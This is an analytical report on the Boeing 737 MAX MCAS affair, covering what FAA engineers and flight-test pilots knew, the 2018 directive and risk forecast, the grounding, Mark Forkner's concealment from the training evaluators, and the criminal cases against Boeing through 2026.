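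The clearest evidence that some FAA staff did not know comes from an engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment. He recommended that the agency grant Boeing's request to take over approval of the assessment, and he told the Inspector General that he had not known of MCAS's greater power at the time, according to The Columbian. The FAA handed approval of the two main MCAS analyses to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, about half a year after FAA pilots learned of the change. By the time it certified the MAX in March 2017, it had delegated all 91 certification plans to Boeing.

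One number would have been enough to alarm that engineer, even without a deep understanding of MCAS, because the analysis he was reviewing still described the weaker version.

After 346 deaths, FAA officials had a motive to say they had not known. But the flight-test staff's knowledge came out even though it reflected badly on the agency, and Boeing's out-of-date filings also fit the engineers' account. A more serious concern is that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review, as Senate Commerce Committee staff wrote. If they did, his reports are more likely to have missed something that managers knew than to have wrongly found that engineers did not know.

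### Why the news did not travel

Flight-test pilots judge whether an aircraft handles as the rules require, and they saw a stronger MCAS as an improvement because Boeing had strengthened it to fix poor handling near a stall. An engineer reviewing a safety analysis considers what happens when a system goes wrong, and would have had reason to review the analysis again after learning that MCAS could move the stabilizer four times as far.

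Flight-test staff probably did not know that the file needed reopening. They could reasonably assume that Boeing had told the engineers through the usual documents, and the engineers could assume that any significant change would appear in those documents. The information could therefore have failed to reach the engineers without either group being careless.

The Inspector General attributed this partly to poor communication within the FAA as well as between the agency and Boeing, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal. Steven Bradbury, the Transportation Department's general counsel, leaned further towards blaming the manufacturer. He wrote in a memo attached to the report that certification depends on "receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers", The Columbian reports.

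### What the 2016 test flights could have shown

On 30 March 2016, Boeing engineers presented the MCAS redesign to the MAX programme's leaders, with slides that included an "FAA Communication Plan". According to the House Transportation Committee, the plan was for Boeing and FAA pilots to try the new software together in an engineering simulator around 13 June, then fly it around 11 July to test procedures and the aircraft's behaviour near a stall.

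This plan is the best evidence that Boeing did not set out to hide the stronger MCAS from the FAA's pilots. It does not prove that the sessions took place on those dates, but it fits the Inspector General's finding that FAA pilots who flew the MAX that summer knew of the change.

The dates also help show which version of MCAS FAA pilots flew. The MAX first flew in January 2016, and Boeing's leaders approved the redesign at the end of March, so an FAA pilot who flew the aircraft in those first months could have encountered only the weaker MCAS. It is unclear whether any FAA flight after July still used the older software, but tests of low-speed stall behaviour should have needed the new version, because Boeing had redesigned MCAS to correct that behaviour.

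Even the stronger version of MCAS would have worked properly in a normal test flight. In a typical stall test, the pilot trims the aircraft at a set speed and then slows it by pulling back on the column. When the angle of attack passed the threshold, MCAS would have moved the stabilizer, the column would have grown heavier as Boeing intended, and the stabilizer would have moved back after the nose came down. A full movement turned the trim wheel for about nine seconds, compared with about two under the old limit. A pilot might have noticed the difference, and an engineer could have read the exact movement from the flight data, but neither would have taken it for a fault.

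A pilot would see MCAS repeat itself only if he used the thumb switches while the angle of attack stayed high. A Boeing test pilot did this on 13 June 2016, around the time of the planned simulator session, and found that MCAS undid his trim. The House committee's account of the episode involves only Boeing people.

Boeing's next change made it less likely that an FAA pilot would have the same experience. At the review meeting on 22 June, Boeing's staff chose to raise the angle of attack at which MCAS activated, so that it would no longer interfere when a pilot trimmed the aircraft at 1.13 times its stall speed. The meeting notes describe this as an "easy fix" that would reduce the workload "when demonstrating cert conditions", meaning the flight conditions Boeing had to demonstrate for certification. FAA pilots were due to fly the new software less than three weeks later.

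If Boeing had made the fix by then, it had removed the repetition from the conditions where FAA pilots were most likely to encounter it. In every other condition, MCAS still reset whenever the pilot released the switches. Nothing in the notes suggests that anyone wanted to conceal the behaviour, which the participants regarded as a nuisance for test pilots. Boeing's staff had treated the repetition as a workload problem in one manoeuvre, so they fixed it only for that manoeuvre.

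The FAA's flight tests therefore could not replace a safety analysis. They could confirm that MCAS helped the aircraft meet the handling rules, but the danger came from a false sensor reading during an ordinary climb, which pilots would not encounter in an aircraft with two working angle-of-attack vanes.

### What Boeing says it disclosed

Most of the claims in Boeing's defence are true but incomplete. Even the House committee accepts that the company told the FAA about MCAS and sometimes called it new. This shows that the FAA knew the function existed, which hardly anyone disputes. The engineers who spoke to the Seattle Times in 2019 said they had the wrong limit for how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, not that they had never heard of it.

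Boeing's statement that it repeatedly told regulators about the extension to low speeds carries more weight, and the Inspector General's 2021 report partly supports it. According to Gates, the report found that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its significance. So some people at the FAA besides the flight-test pilots probably heard that MCAS now operated at low speed.

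Those listeners learned the conditions in which MCAS operated, which did not tell them how far it could move the stabilizer. An engineer who hears that a system now covers more conditions can reasonably assume that it does the same thing in the new ones. Boeing's statement to the committee describes the operating range and does not mention 2.5 degrees. Boeing's own staff thought the change was minor, so they may well have described it that way in good faith. The Inspector General concluded that key FAA staff did not adequately understand how and when MCAS activated, or the risk of several false activations on one flight.

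Boeing also says that FAA staff watched the expanded MCAS operate during certification flight tests. The finding about flight-test staff supports this, but they could learn very little about a failure from a flight on which everything worked.

Boeing can also argue that if it told the FAA's pilots that MCAS had been strengthened, it told the FAA, because the FAA is a single agency and a manufacturer cannot control whether its staff share information with each other. On this view, the pilots, not Boeing, were at fault if the agency's engineers weren't told. This argument is stronger than Boeing's critics usually allow.

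The argument fails because Boeing had to show the FAA that the design was safe through its certification documents, not through briefings and test flights, and it had left those documents unchanged. An FAA engineer reviewing a safety analysis is entitled to assume that it describes the aircraft the manufacturer is building. Because its flight-test staff knew about the change, the FAA is partly responsible for its engineers' ignorance, but Boeing's documents were still wrong.

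Boeing originally told the Seattle Times that the FAA had considered MCAS's final configuration and operating parameters. This is accurate only in a loose sense. FAA pilots flew the redesigned MCAS and the agency signed the certificate, but the people responsible for assessing what would happen if MCAS failed had considered a different configuration. When the Inspector General's first report came out, Boeing did not repeat the claim in the statement quoted by The Nation Thailand, saying instead that it was committed to transparency with the FAA and had made significant changes to how it supports certification.

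### What the international panel could establish

The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined Boeing's compliance documents. It accepted that the FAA knew something about MCAS, but found that the documents would not have shown the agency's technical staff how far MCAS could move the stabilizer.

This finding proves that an FAA engineer could not have learned the real limit from the filings. Critics of Boeing sometimes use it as proof that the FAA did not know the limit, but it does not cover what Boeing's staff said in meetings with the FAA. Someone at Boeing could have told an FAA engineer the 2.5-degree figure in a meeting without it appearing in the filings. The panel also cautioned that its findings reflected the information it had received and the time available.

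The Inspector General's interviews partly address this. They record what people remembered, while the panel relied on what Boeing had filed, and both support the same conclusion about the engineers. The interviews don't establish how much Boeing said in its briefings about the size of each movement. Slides or minutes from those meetings would be better evidence than anyone's memory four years later.

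### The November 2018 directive

The FAA learned the essential facts quickly after the Lion Air crash. On 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash, Boeing sent MAX operators a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. Without naming MCAS, Boeing warned that the stabilizer could move nose-down in increments of up to ten seconds, and that the movement could start again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches.

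An engineer with the FAA's copy of the safety analysis might already have noticed a problem. A single MCAS movement would last just over two seconds under the 0.6-degree limit, whereas a movement of up to ten seconds matches a limit of 2.5 degrees.

The next day, 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order that required operators to add instructions to the MAX's flight manual. Crews were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure if they saw uncommanded stabilizer movement together with symptoms such as a shaking control column or disagreeing airspeeds. The FAA wrote that one falsely high reading could produce "repeated nose-down trim commands" and lead to "possible impact with terrain". From that date the FAA was on record as knowing that false activations could repeat and could bring down an aircraft. The directive did not include how far the stabilizer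 could move.

Like Boeing's bulletin, it did not name MCAS. The New York Times reported that an FAA manager had told engineers at the last minute to delete the only mention of the system. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator the following year, confirmed the deletion in written answers to the House committee. He wrote that the FAA removed the mention because MCAS's role in the crash was still unclear and because an unfamiliar name that appeared nowhere in the pilots' documents might confuse a crew in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabilizer and respond without diagnosing MCAS.

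The first reason is hard to reconcile with another of his answers, in which he wrote that by the time of the directive the FAA had already decided that the permanent remedy was a design change to address MCAS. To have decided that, the FAA must have thought MCAS was involved.

The argument about confusion is better, because a crew with a shaking column and a falling nose needs an action to take, and the name of a software function would not have given them one. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed in her own answers to the committee. She wrote that the directive listed many symptoms that did not point clearly to MCAS, and that they differed from the cues of an ordinary runaway, which made the problem slower to diagnose. Pilots also received no training in MCAS or explanation of how it used the sensor readings.

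The Ethiopian flight fits parts of both arguments. Its crew, flying four months after the directive, used the cutout switches as the procedure required, but only after MCAS had moved the stabilizer too far for them to bring it back by hand. The directive described what pilots should do but included little to help them recognise when to do it.

The FAA's concern about an unfamiliar name was out of date within three days. On 10 November, after airlines asked for more information, Boeing sent 737 operators a message that named MCAS and explained when it activated, how fast and how far it moved the stabilizer, and that it could activate repeatedly. Most pilots first learned of MCAS from this message or the press coverage that followed. FAA engineers could also compare the message's figure for stabilizer movement with their files.

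### A forecast of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 further fatal crashes, with over 2,900 deaths, even allowing for the November directive. The estimate covered about 30 years and a fleet that the FAA expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), its standard method for calculating the risk to a whole fleet from a known fault. Staff presented the analysis on 11 December to a review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office.

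The House committee points out that this amounts to a fatal crash every two years. The FAA did not expect the MAX to fly unchanged for 30 years, however, because it expected Boeing to have new software ready by July 2019. In late November, a Boeing official had told the American Airlines pilots' union that the work would take "maybe six weeks-ish". The number that mattered for the decision was therefore the risk over the next few months, and a rough version of it can be worked out from the forecast:

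4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years

144,000 aircraft-years ÷ 15 crashes = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

Airlines had about 240 MAX aircraft at the time of the Lion Air crash and 387 by the following March. If deliveries had continued at that pace, the fleet would have flown about 235 aircraft-years between the forecast and July 2019. At one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 1 in 40. This calculation simplifies by spreading the risk evenly over the fleet's life, but it shows how officials could see a forecast of 15 crashes and still accept the risk of letting the aircraft fly.

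The result depended heavily on the FAA's assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation. Under that assumption, the 15 forecast crashes imply roughly 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. Assuming that one crew in ten would fail instead would have raised the forecast to 150 crashes, and the chance of losing another aircraft before July to about one in four.

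There was little evidence that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover. The House committee calls the figure unrealistic in view of Boeing's 2012 simulator session, in which one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. That is a fair criticism of Boeing but a weaker one of the FAA's analysts, because the committee found no sign that Boeing had shared the result with the agency. The analysts could have learned more from airline service. By December 2018 two airline crews had experienced the malfunction, on consecutive days in the same aircraft. One crew died, and the other needed a third pilot in the cockpit to suggest the cutout switches. Two cases cannot establish a rate, but if only one crew in 100 failed to recover, the chance of a crash in the first two cases would have been about one in 50.

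A second crash happened within about four months of the directive. At the forecast's rate, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1 in 90. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it is much more likely that pilots were worse at recognising the failure than the analysis assumed.

Later reviews criticised the method, TARAM, as well as the input. A National Academy of Sciences report found that FAA staff lacked sufficient training and expertise in TARAM and that the public had limited access to its guidance, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. The Inspector General's third review found that the FAA's guidance on such assessments was a decade old, AVweb reports, but concluded that the agency's steps after the accidents followed its process, according to HSToday.

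It is still unclear who in the FAA's leadership saw the forecast. The agency gave the House committee the analysis, but would not say who had known of it at the time and would not hand over internal messages about it. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he knew the method but was "not familiar with the details" of how it was used in this case.

### The review that never finished

The FAA made its forecast before its engineers fully understood MCAS. The New York Times reported that after the Lion Air crash, the engineers were shocked to find no complete analysis of MCAS in their files. The safety review they did have did not mention that the system could push the nose down hard or trigger repeatedly.

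Boeing explained part of the reason on 17 December 2018, in a presentation to FAA officials on how it had developed and certified MCAS. The company acknowledged that its hazard assessment described the failure using "preliminary" authority limits and that it had not updated the document to match the certified design. It also admitted the gaps in its study of single and multiple failures. Boeing said that none of this broke any process or rule. So by mid-December at the latest, Boeing had confirmed to the FAA that an analysis behind the certificate contained the wrong limit.

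In early January 2019, nearly 20 months after airlines started flying the MAX, the FAA began reviewing how it had certified MCAS. It also held a series of meetings with Boeing and asked detailed questions. Several certification engineers said they first learned fully how the system worked only then, two months after the directive meant to protect crews from it.

The FAA's Boeing oversight office, the BASOO, wrote up the review in a draft dated 8 February 2019. The draft found problems with Boeing's documentation but no breach of the rules. Evidence for some of Boeing's safety claims was missing from the documents listed in the certification plans, and Boeing had to supply e-mails and internal coordination sheets to fill the gaps. The draft also noted assumptions that Boeing had made and the FAA had accepted. It listed these matters as opportunities for improvement that did "not require corrective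 action".

The House committee's report does not settle whether the coordination sheets that Boeing supplied for the review included its sheets on MCAS. The MCAS sheets contained both the 2.5-degree limit and the test pilot's ten-second reaction. Boeing told the committee in February 2020 that it could find no record of having shared them with the FAA. If they were part of the review, the BASOO had the ten-second result a month before the Ethiopian crash, but the sheets Boeing supplied may equally have been about something else.

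The draft is weak evidence about Boeing's conduct, but it shows that by early February the FAA office overseeing Boeing understood that it had certified MCAS on incomplete information and did not regard this as urgent.

The FAA never completed the report. Managers told the Inspector General that it was still under review when the second MAX crashed, and that they then considered it "overtaken by events". The FAA refused to give the House committee a copy but let committee staff read the draft remotely in May 2020. The staff could see from the file's metadata that an FAA employee had opened and printed it on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash.

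### Why managers kept the MAX flying

Bahrami worked for an industry association during most of the MAX's certification and returned to the FAA in July 2017. In December 2019 House committee staff asked him whether what the FAA had learned after the Lion Air crash had raised serious red flags for him. They listed the single sensor, the redesign of MCAS and the lack of a risk assessment of that redesign. "No, it did not," he replied, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. He agreed that the real remedy was new software, but said the FAA had decided it could wait.

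His view was consistent with how the FAA had certified the aircraft. If pilots are part of the safety system, a directive reminding them of the right procedure is a reasonable temporary fix. But the crash was evidence against relying on pilots in this way. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and his colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air accident was a "one-off", two months after FAA analysts had forecast more accidents.

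He also said he could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. E-mails that Boeing gave the committee show that Elizabeth Pasztor, the vice president who led Boeing's delegated unit, asked him on 24 January for a few minutes to discuss Lion Air. The e-mails also show that they arranged a call for the next day, but the committee could not establish whether it took place.

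### The grounding

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019. On Monday the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to draw conclusions from or act on. By Tuesday China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding the plane.

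Bahrami told the committee that Pasztor and other Boeing staff called him on Wednesday morning with new information. They overlaid the flight paths of the two accident aircraft on a screen to show him that they were similar. They also reported that investigators in Ethiopia had found a part of the flap mechanism in the retracted position, which mattered because MCAS operates only with the flaps up. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet". The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m. on 13 March 2019 (a timeline in the House committee's report misprints the year as 2020). It was the last major regulator to act, and 59 airlines were flying the aircraft by then.

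According to AVweb, the Inspector General's third review found that the FAA delayed grounding the MAX so that it could obtain and interpret more detailed data, not because managers had overridden their staff's recommendations. But that data concerned only whether the second crash had the same cause as the first. By then the FAA had known for four months that one faulty vane could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and for three months that its own analysts expected this to destroy more aircraft.

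## Did Boeing deceive the FAA officials who set pilot training?

Boeing admitted in January 2021 that it had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group through two of its technical pilots, who concealed that MCAS now operated at low speed. A jury later acquitted the senior of the two, Mark Forkner, of defrauding airlines, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing without a trial. The admission covers the speeds at which MCAS operated but gives no figure for how far it could move the stabilizer.

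### Five levels of training

Pilots who already fly one version of an airliner need to learn only what is different about the next. The Aircraft Evaluation Group sets the level of that training, from A to E. At Level A, a pilot reads a bulletin or a revised manual. Level B is a computer course that a pilot can finish in a few hours from anywhere. Level C adds practice on a device that reproduces particular systems. Level D generally means a session in a full-flight simulator, and Level E is the most demanding.

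The group publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also covers what the manufacturer must put in manuals and training materials for US airlines. The same officials therefore decided whether pilots would need simulator training and whether the manuals and training materials would mention MCAS.

These officials relied on Boeing's Flight Technical Team, which Forkner led, for information about the MAX. According to the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, this team was separate from the Boeing staff who dealt with the FAA on airworthiness. Boeing's airworthiness staff could therefore tell their FAA counterparts about a design change without anyone who worked on training hearing of it.

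### What a simulator would have cost

Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B training to fly the MAX. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Transportation Committee that this was a "design objective". Level B training would let airlines that flew the NG put their pilots on the MAX almost at once, which gave them a reason not to switch to Airbus. The FAA eventually estimated that the approved course took about two hours.

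Southwest Airlines, which flew only 737s, had the most to lose from a tougher training requirement. In December 2011, Boeing promised to pay it $1 million for each MAX delivered if its pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required a simulator or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also cover the direct cost beyond ten hours. Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft when the FAA grounded the fleet and planned to have nearly 400 by 2026, so the $1 million payments could have totaled between $34 million and almost $400 million. A simulator requirement might not have triggered those payments, because pilots could still have flown both versions after completing the session.

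There were also very few MAX simulators. In January 2020 Southwest had three, and nearly 10,000 pilots. If two pilots shared each four-hour session and the simulators ran 20 hours a day, Southwest could have trained 30 pilots a day and finished in about eleven months. American Airlines, with one simulator and 4,200 pilots for its 737s, would have needed about fourteen.

Boeing sold the MAX as if the FAA had already decided what training its pilots would need. In a July 2014 press release, it said that NG pilots would not need a simulator course, more than two years before the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group gave even a provisional answer. The FAA had not agreed to this when an official at Rockwell Collins, an avionics supplier, asked about it in April 2015. In a May 2015 memo, the Aircraft Evaluation Group still expected several systems on the MAX to require simulator training, though MCAS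 was not among them.

The House committee found that Boeing also left a synthetic airspeed indicator, which works out airspeed from other data, out of the MAX, partly because including it might have led to simulator training. In December 2014 Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders", because he would have cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". In February 2015 he asked the programme's leaders to intervene with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which did not commit to a training level until late 2016.

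This gave the people who supplied the FAA's information a strong reason to dislike any new difference between the two aircraft, although none of it was illegal and every manufacturer wants its customers' training to be cheap.

### The request of 30 March 2016

Boeing at first told at least one customer about MCAS, and its early descriptions of the function to that customer and to the FAA were accurate at the time. In July 2014 Forkner and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation, in which two slides described MCAS as operating near a stall and outside normal flight. In June 2015 Boeing briefed the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in similar terms. Forkner and another employee then repeated to one of the group's officials that MCAS worked only in high-speed windup turns. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) of Forkner gives the range they described as Mach 0.7 to 0.8.

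On 30 March 2016 the MAX programme's leaders approved the stronger MCAS. A few hours later Forkner e-mailed an FAA official, arguing that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the flight crew operations manual and the training documents. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed. According to Boeing's later account, nobody had told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about the stronger version.

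Forkner's argument was reasonable for the old version of MCAS. That version also needed a high g-force to activate, so a bad vane alone could not have triggered it during an ordinary climb. An airline pilot would probably never have encountered it, whether it was working or had failed. But by the day Forkner used the argument, the redesign had made both parts of it false.

There is little to suggest that Forkner knew about the redesign when he made the request, though the timing looks damning. The House committee's staff found no evidence on whether anyone had told him, and they could not interview him. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, both said that someone should have told Forkner's team, but neither was certain that anyone had. Leverkuhn said he did not know that Forkner was making the request, and Teal did not recall. Prosecutors dated the deception from November 2016,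 so they did not allege that he lied in March.

Boeing therefore gave the FAA false information that spring, possibly without any individual lying. Its leaders knew that MCAS had changed, but its representative described the version he had last heard about.

On 16 August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally set the training at Level B. Forkner told colleagues that programme management was "VERY happy", and noted that the approval assumed "no significant systems changes to the airplane". Boeing had made such a change four and a half months earlier. In September the company gave its technical pilots an internal award for helping to secure Level B.

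### The messages of November 2016

On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS began to operate at a speed he did not expect. He wrote to a colleague on the technical team that day: "Oh shocker alerT!" He said MCAS was now active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant in the sim on me". Mach 0.2 is about 130 knots near sea level, a speed typical of take-off and landing. The colleague replied that they would have to update the description of speed trim in the manual. A Boeing group had decided in 2013 to present MCAS to outsiders under that heading. Forkner wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case".

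These messages are the best evidence in Forkner's favour for the period before that date. Two pilots chatting in private had no reason to feign surprise, so they almost certainly had not known of the low-speed version in March or August. But they count against him from that day on, because he had recognised that what the FAA believed was wrong, and his colleague had seen that the manual needed changing.

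Even so, it isn't clear from the chat how sure Forkner was. He added that this was "at least" what a simulator engineer thought was happening, and a simulator can behave differently from the aircraft. But the indictment also alleges that around the same time he asked a senior MAX engineer about MCAS, and that the engineer confirmed it was no longer limited to high-speed windup turns.

The Aircraft Evaluation Group could have learned of the change at several points over the next two months. Soon after the simulator session, one of its officials asked Forkner how it had gone, and according to Boeing's admissions he left out what he had found. On 17 November the group sent Boeing a draft of its board report. Boeing returned it on 22 November with an edit from Forkner that removed a reference to MCAS and explained, "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope."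 On 17 January 2017 he reminded the group by e-mail to delete MCAS from the flight controls entries, since it was "way outside the normal operating envelope".

Both requests relied on the FAA's earlier agreement, which was based on the old description. If Forkner believed what he had written on 15 November, he knew that the reason he gave was no longer true. He also had a motive to keep quiet. Five days before the simulator session, in an e-mail about a different flight control change, he had warned colleagues that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the training decision.

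Nothing in these messages shows that he knew the new limit was 2.5 degrees, that MCAS relied on one vane, or that it could activate repeatedly after a false reading. He did know it operated at low speed. An FAA official who knew this might have asked about the rest, and would at least have known that the case for leaving MCAS out of the manuals no longer held.

The group published its report on 5 July 2017. It specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Forkner sent copies to airlines two days later. He had just talked one foreign customer out of requiring simulator sessions, and that December he boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". He left in July 2018 to work for Southwest. Boeing reversed its position in January 2020 and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

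### What Boeing admitted

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, a crime that can consist of dishonestly obstructing a government agency's work without taking any money. The department agreed the same day to defer prosecution for three years, and Boeing agreed to a set of facts that it could not dispute if the case went to trial.

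According to those facts, Forkner and his colleague, whom the agreement does not name, intentionally withheld what they knew about MCAS to protect the Level B decision. The Aircraft Evaluation Group learned of the low-speed version only after the Lion Air crash, and the concealment continued after that. The colleague, who had by then succeeded Forkner as chief technical pilot, told an official of the group that he had not known of MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to tell the group in a presentation that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS, without mentioning the messages of November 2016.

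Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion was compensation to airlines for the grounding, less whatever Boeing had already paid them, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The remaining $243.6 million was a fine equal to what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, based on its own estimate of the training's cost.

Boeing's admission is strong evidence that it misled the Aircraft Evaluation Group, because the e-mails and messages behind it were written at the time for other purposes. It is weaker evidence of who was responsible, because Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated the text, and a company facing a criminal charge benefits if the blame is limited to two pilots who have since left the job or the team. The Justice Department said that involvement was limited in this way and that senior management had not facilitated it, and gave this as one reason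 for not imposing an independent monitor.

Another reason it gave was that other Boeing employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS now operated over a wider range. This disclosure supports part of Boeing's defence in the larger dispute and is consistent with what the Inspector General found about the flight-test staff.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

A grand jury in Texas indicted Forkner on six counts on 14 October 2021 (AIN, 2021). The first two accused him of fraud involving an aircraft part, because he had sent two airlines a board report that left out MCAS. The other four alleged wire fraud over invoices that Boeing had sent the same airlines for MAX aircraft in 2017 and 2018. The indictment did not charge him with the conspiracy that Boeing had admitted.

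On 8 February 2022, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas granted Forkner's motion to dismiss the two aircraft-part counts before trial (*United States v. Forkner*, 2022). The statute defines a "part" as such things as a frame, an engine or a piece of equipment, whereas MCAS is a software function. Boeing had agreed in 2021 that MCAS was an aircraft part, but the version of the facts it signed in 2025 omits that statement.

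Forkner's lawyers argued that he never learned of the change, that the FAA knew about it anyway, and that it was immaterial (Gerger Hennessy Martin, *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial*, 2022, slides from a legal conference).

The first argument is convincing for the period before November 2016. To accept it after that, a jury must believe that he thought the simulator's behaviour was a quirk of the simulator, and must doubt the engineer who allegedly confirmed the change to him. The slides list a phone call alongside the chat, and that call is presumably his conversation with the engineer.

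The second argument is true of the FAA's flight-test pilots, but Forkner's job was to inform the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose staff did not know.

Whether the change was material depends on the decision in question. The group might not have required a simulator even if it had known about the low-speed version. In 2015 it had expected several other systems to need one, but it later accepted Level B training. The only recorded reason for leaving MCAS out of the manuals, however, was that it operated outside normal flight. Had the group known this was no longer true, pilots might have read about MCAS even if they had still trained on a tablet.

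On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner on the four remaining counts. To convict, it would have had to find beyond reasonable doubt that he had schemed to take money from airlines and that the invoices were part of the scheme. His lawyers summarised the prosecution's theory as defrauding customers by not telling them that he had hidden information from the FAA. The acquittal therefore does not settle whether he deceived the FAA. Jurors could have believed that he never understood the change, or they could have thought that he did deceive the FAA and still found the fraud against airlines unproven.

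Forkner's acquittal protects him from punishment on those charges, and he never agreed to the facts in Boeing's agreement. But the acquittal did not release Boeing from its own admission, which is also based on his colleague's conduct.

### The case against the company

Boeing's case continued for another four years without a trial. The table's dates up to 2025 come from the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, and the last comes from *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas.

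| Date | Step | What it settled about the deception |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 | Judge Reed O'Connor rules that relatives of the dead are crime victims | That Boeing's conspiracy directly harmed them |
| 14 May 2024 | The department declares that Boeing has breached the 2021 agreement | Nothing new |
| 5 December 2024 | O'Connor rejects a plea deal | Nothing; Boeing remains unconvicted |
| 29 May 2025 | The department and Boeing sign a non-prosecution agreement | Boeing again admits the facts, and that they broke the law |
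| 6 November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge | Nothing |
| 31 March 2026 | The appeals court rejects the families' petitions | Nothing |

O'Connor's ruling of October 2022 comes closest to a judicial finding that the deception contributed to the crashes. He was deciding, without a trial, whether the families had rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to be heard and consulted. Boeing pleaded not guilty when he ordered it to appear in court in January 2023. The 2021 agreement did not require a guilty plea, only that Boeing not contradict the facts set out in it.

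The 2024 breach concerned manufacturing, not MCAS. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) lists the failures, including factory work done out of sequence, missing records of parts that workers had removed, and false inspection stamps at the South Carolina plant that builds the 787. The department faulted Boeing for not extending its anti-fraud safeguards to manufacturing, where false records could lead to false certificates.

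But the breach allowed prosecutors to revive the 2021 charge. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to it, according to the Justice Department's proposed plea agreement. A conviction would have established the company's guilt in law, but again without a trial to test the evidence. O'Connor rejected the deal because he objected to the terms for choosing and supervising an independent monitor. He then set a trial date but cancelled it in June 2025, after the department changed course.

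The 2025 agreement required Boeing to pay a further $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million for the victims' families, about $1.3 million for each person who died. Boeing also had to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The new fine and the earlier one together reach the legal maximum. Boeing promised not to contradict its admissions in public. It hired a compliance consultant of its choice instead of a monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

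O'Connor granted the dismissal reluctantly. He said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no authority to reject it, Insurance Journal reported. His order found that the government had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons. A dismissal at the prosecutors' request does not decide whether the defendant committed the crime, so the order neither cleared Boeing nor undid its admissions.

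### The families' objections

The victims' relatives object first to how the government made its deals. In February 2020 the Justice Department told a representative of the Ethiopian victims' families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, which was untrue. It later apologised for what it called an internal miscommunication. The department also negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. O'Connor ruled in 2023 that this had violated their rights, though he found that the government had made a legal error and had not acted in bad faith.

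Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives also think the agreed facts are too narrow. In July 2024 they filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024), which kept the 55 facts that Boeing and the government had accepted and added more. They called the official version a "limited recitation". They have a point, since the official version is about two pilots and one FAA group and leaves out most of what the House committee and the Inspector General found about the single vane, the hazard ratings and the out-of-date safety analysis. But prosecutors needed only enough facts to prove the offence they had charged.

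Thirty-one families asked the appeals court to revive the case at a hearing on 5 February 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They argued that the government had misled them about the timing of the 2025 agreement and about its power to refile the charge, and that the dismissal was against the public interest. The three judges rejected the first two arguments, finding that prosecutors had consulted the families in a video call in May 2025 and that the Justice Department could still prosecute if Boeing broke the new agreement. They also held that the victims' rights law gave them no jurisdiction to review the dismissal.

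The judges also held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had ended the government's obligations under it. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objected in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had turned the families away in 2023 for coming too early and was now turning them away for coming too late. That is a fair description of what happened, but the 2023 judges had left open the possibility of new petitions, and the breach came afterwards.

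In April the families asked the full court to review the ruling, arguing that it let companies escape through a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reported on 26 May that the court had refused. O'Connor's dismissal was without prejudice, so the government can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, which runs until at least May 2027.

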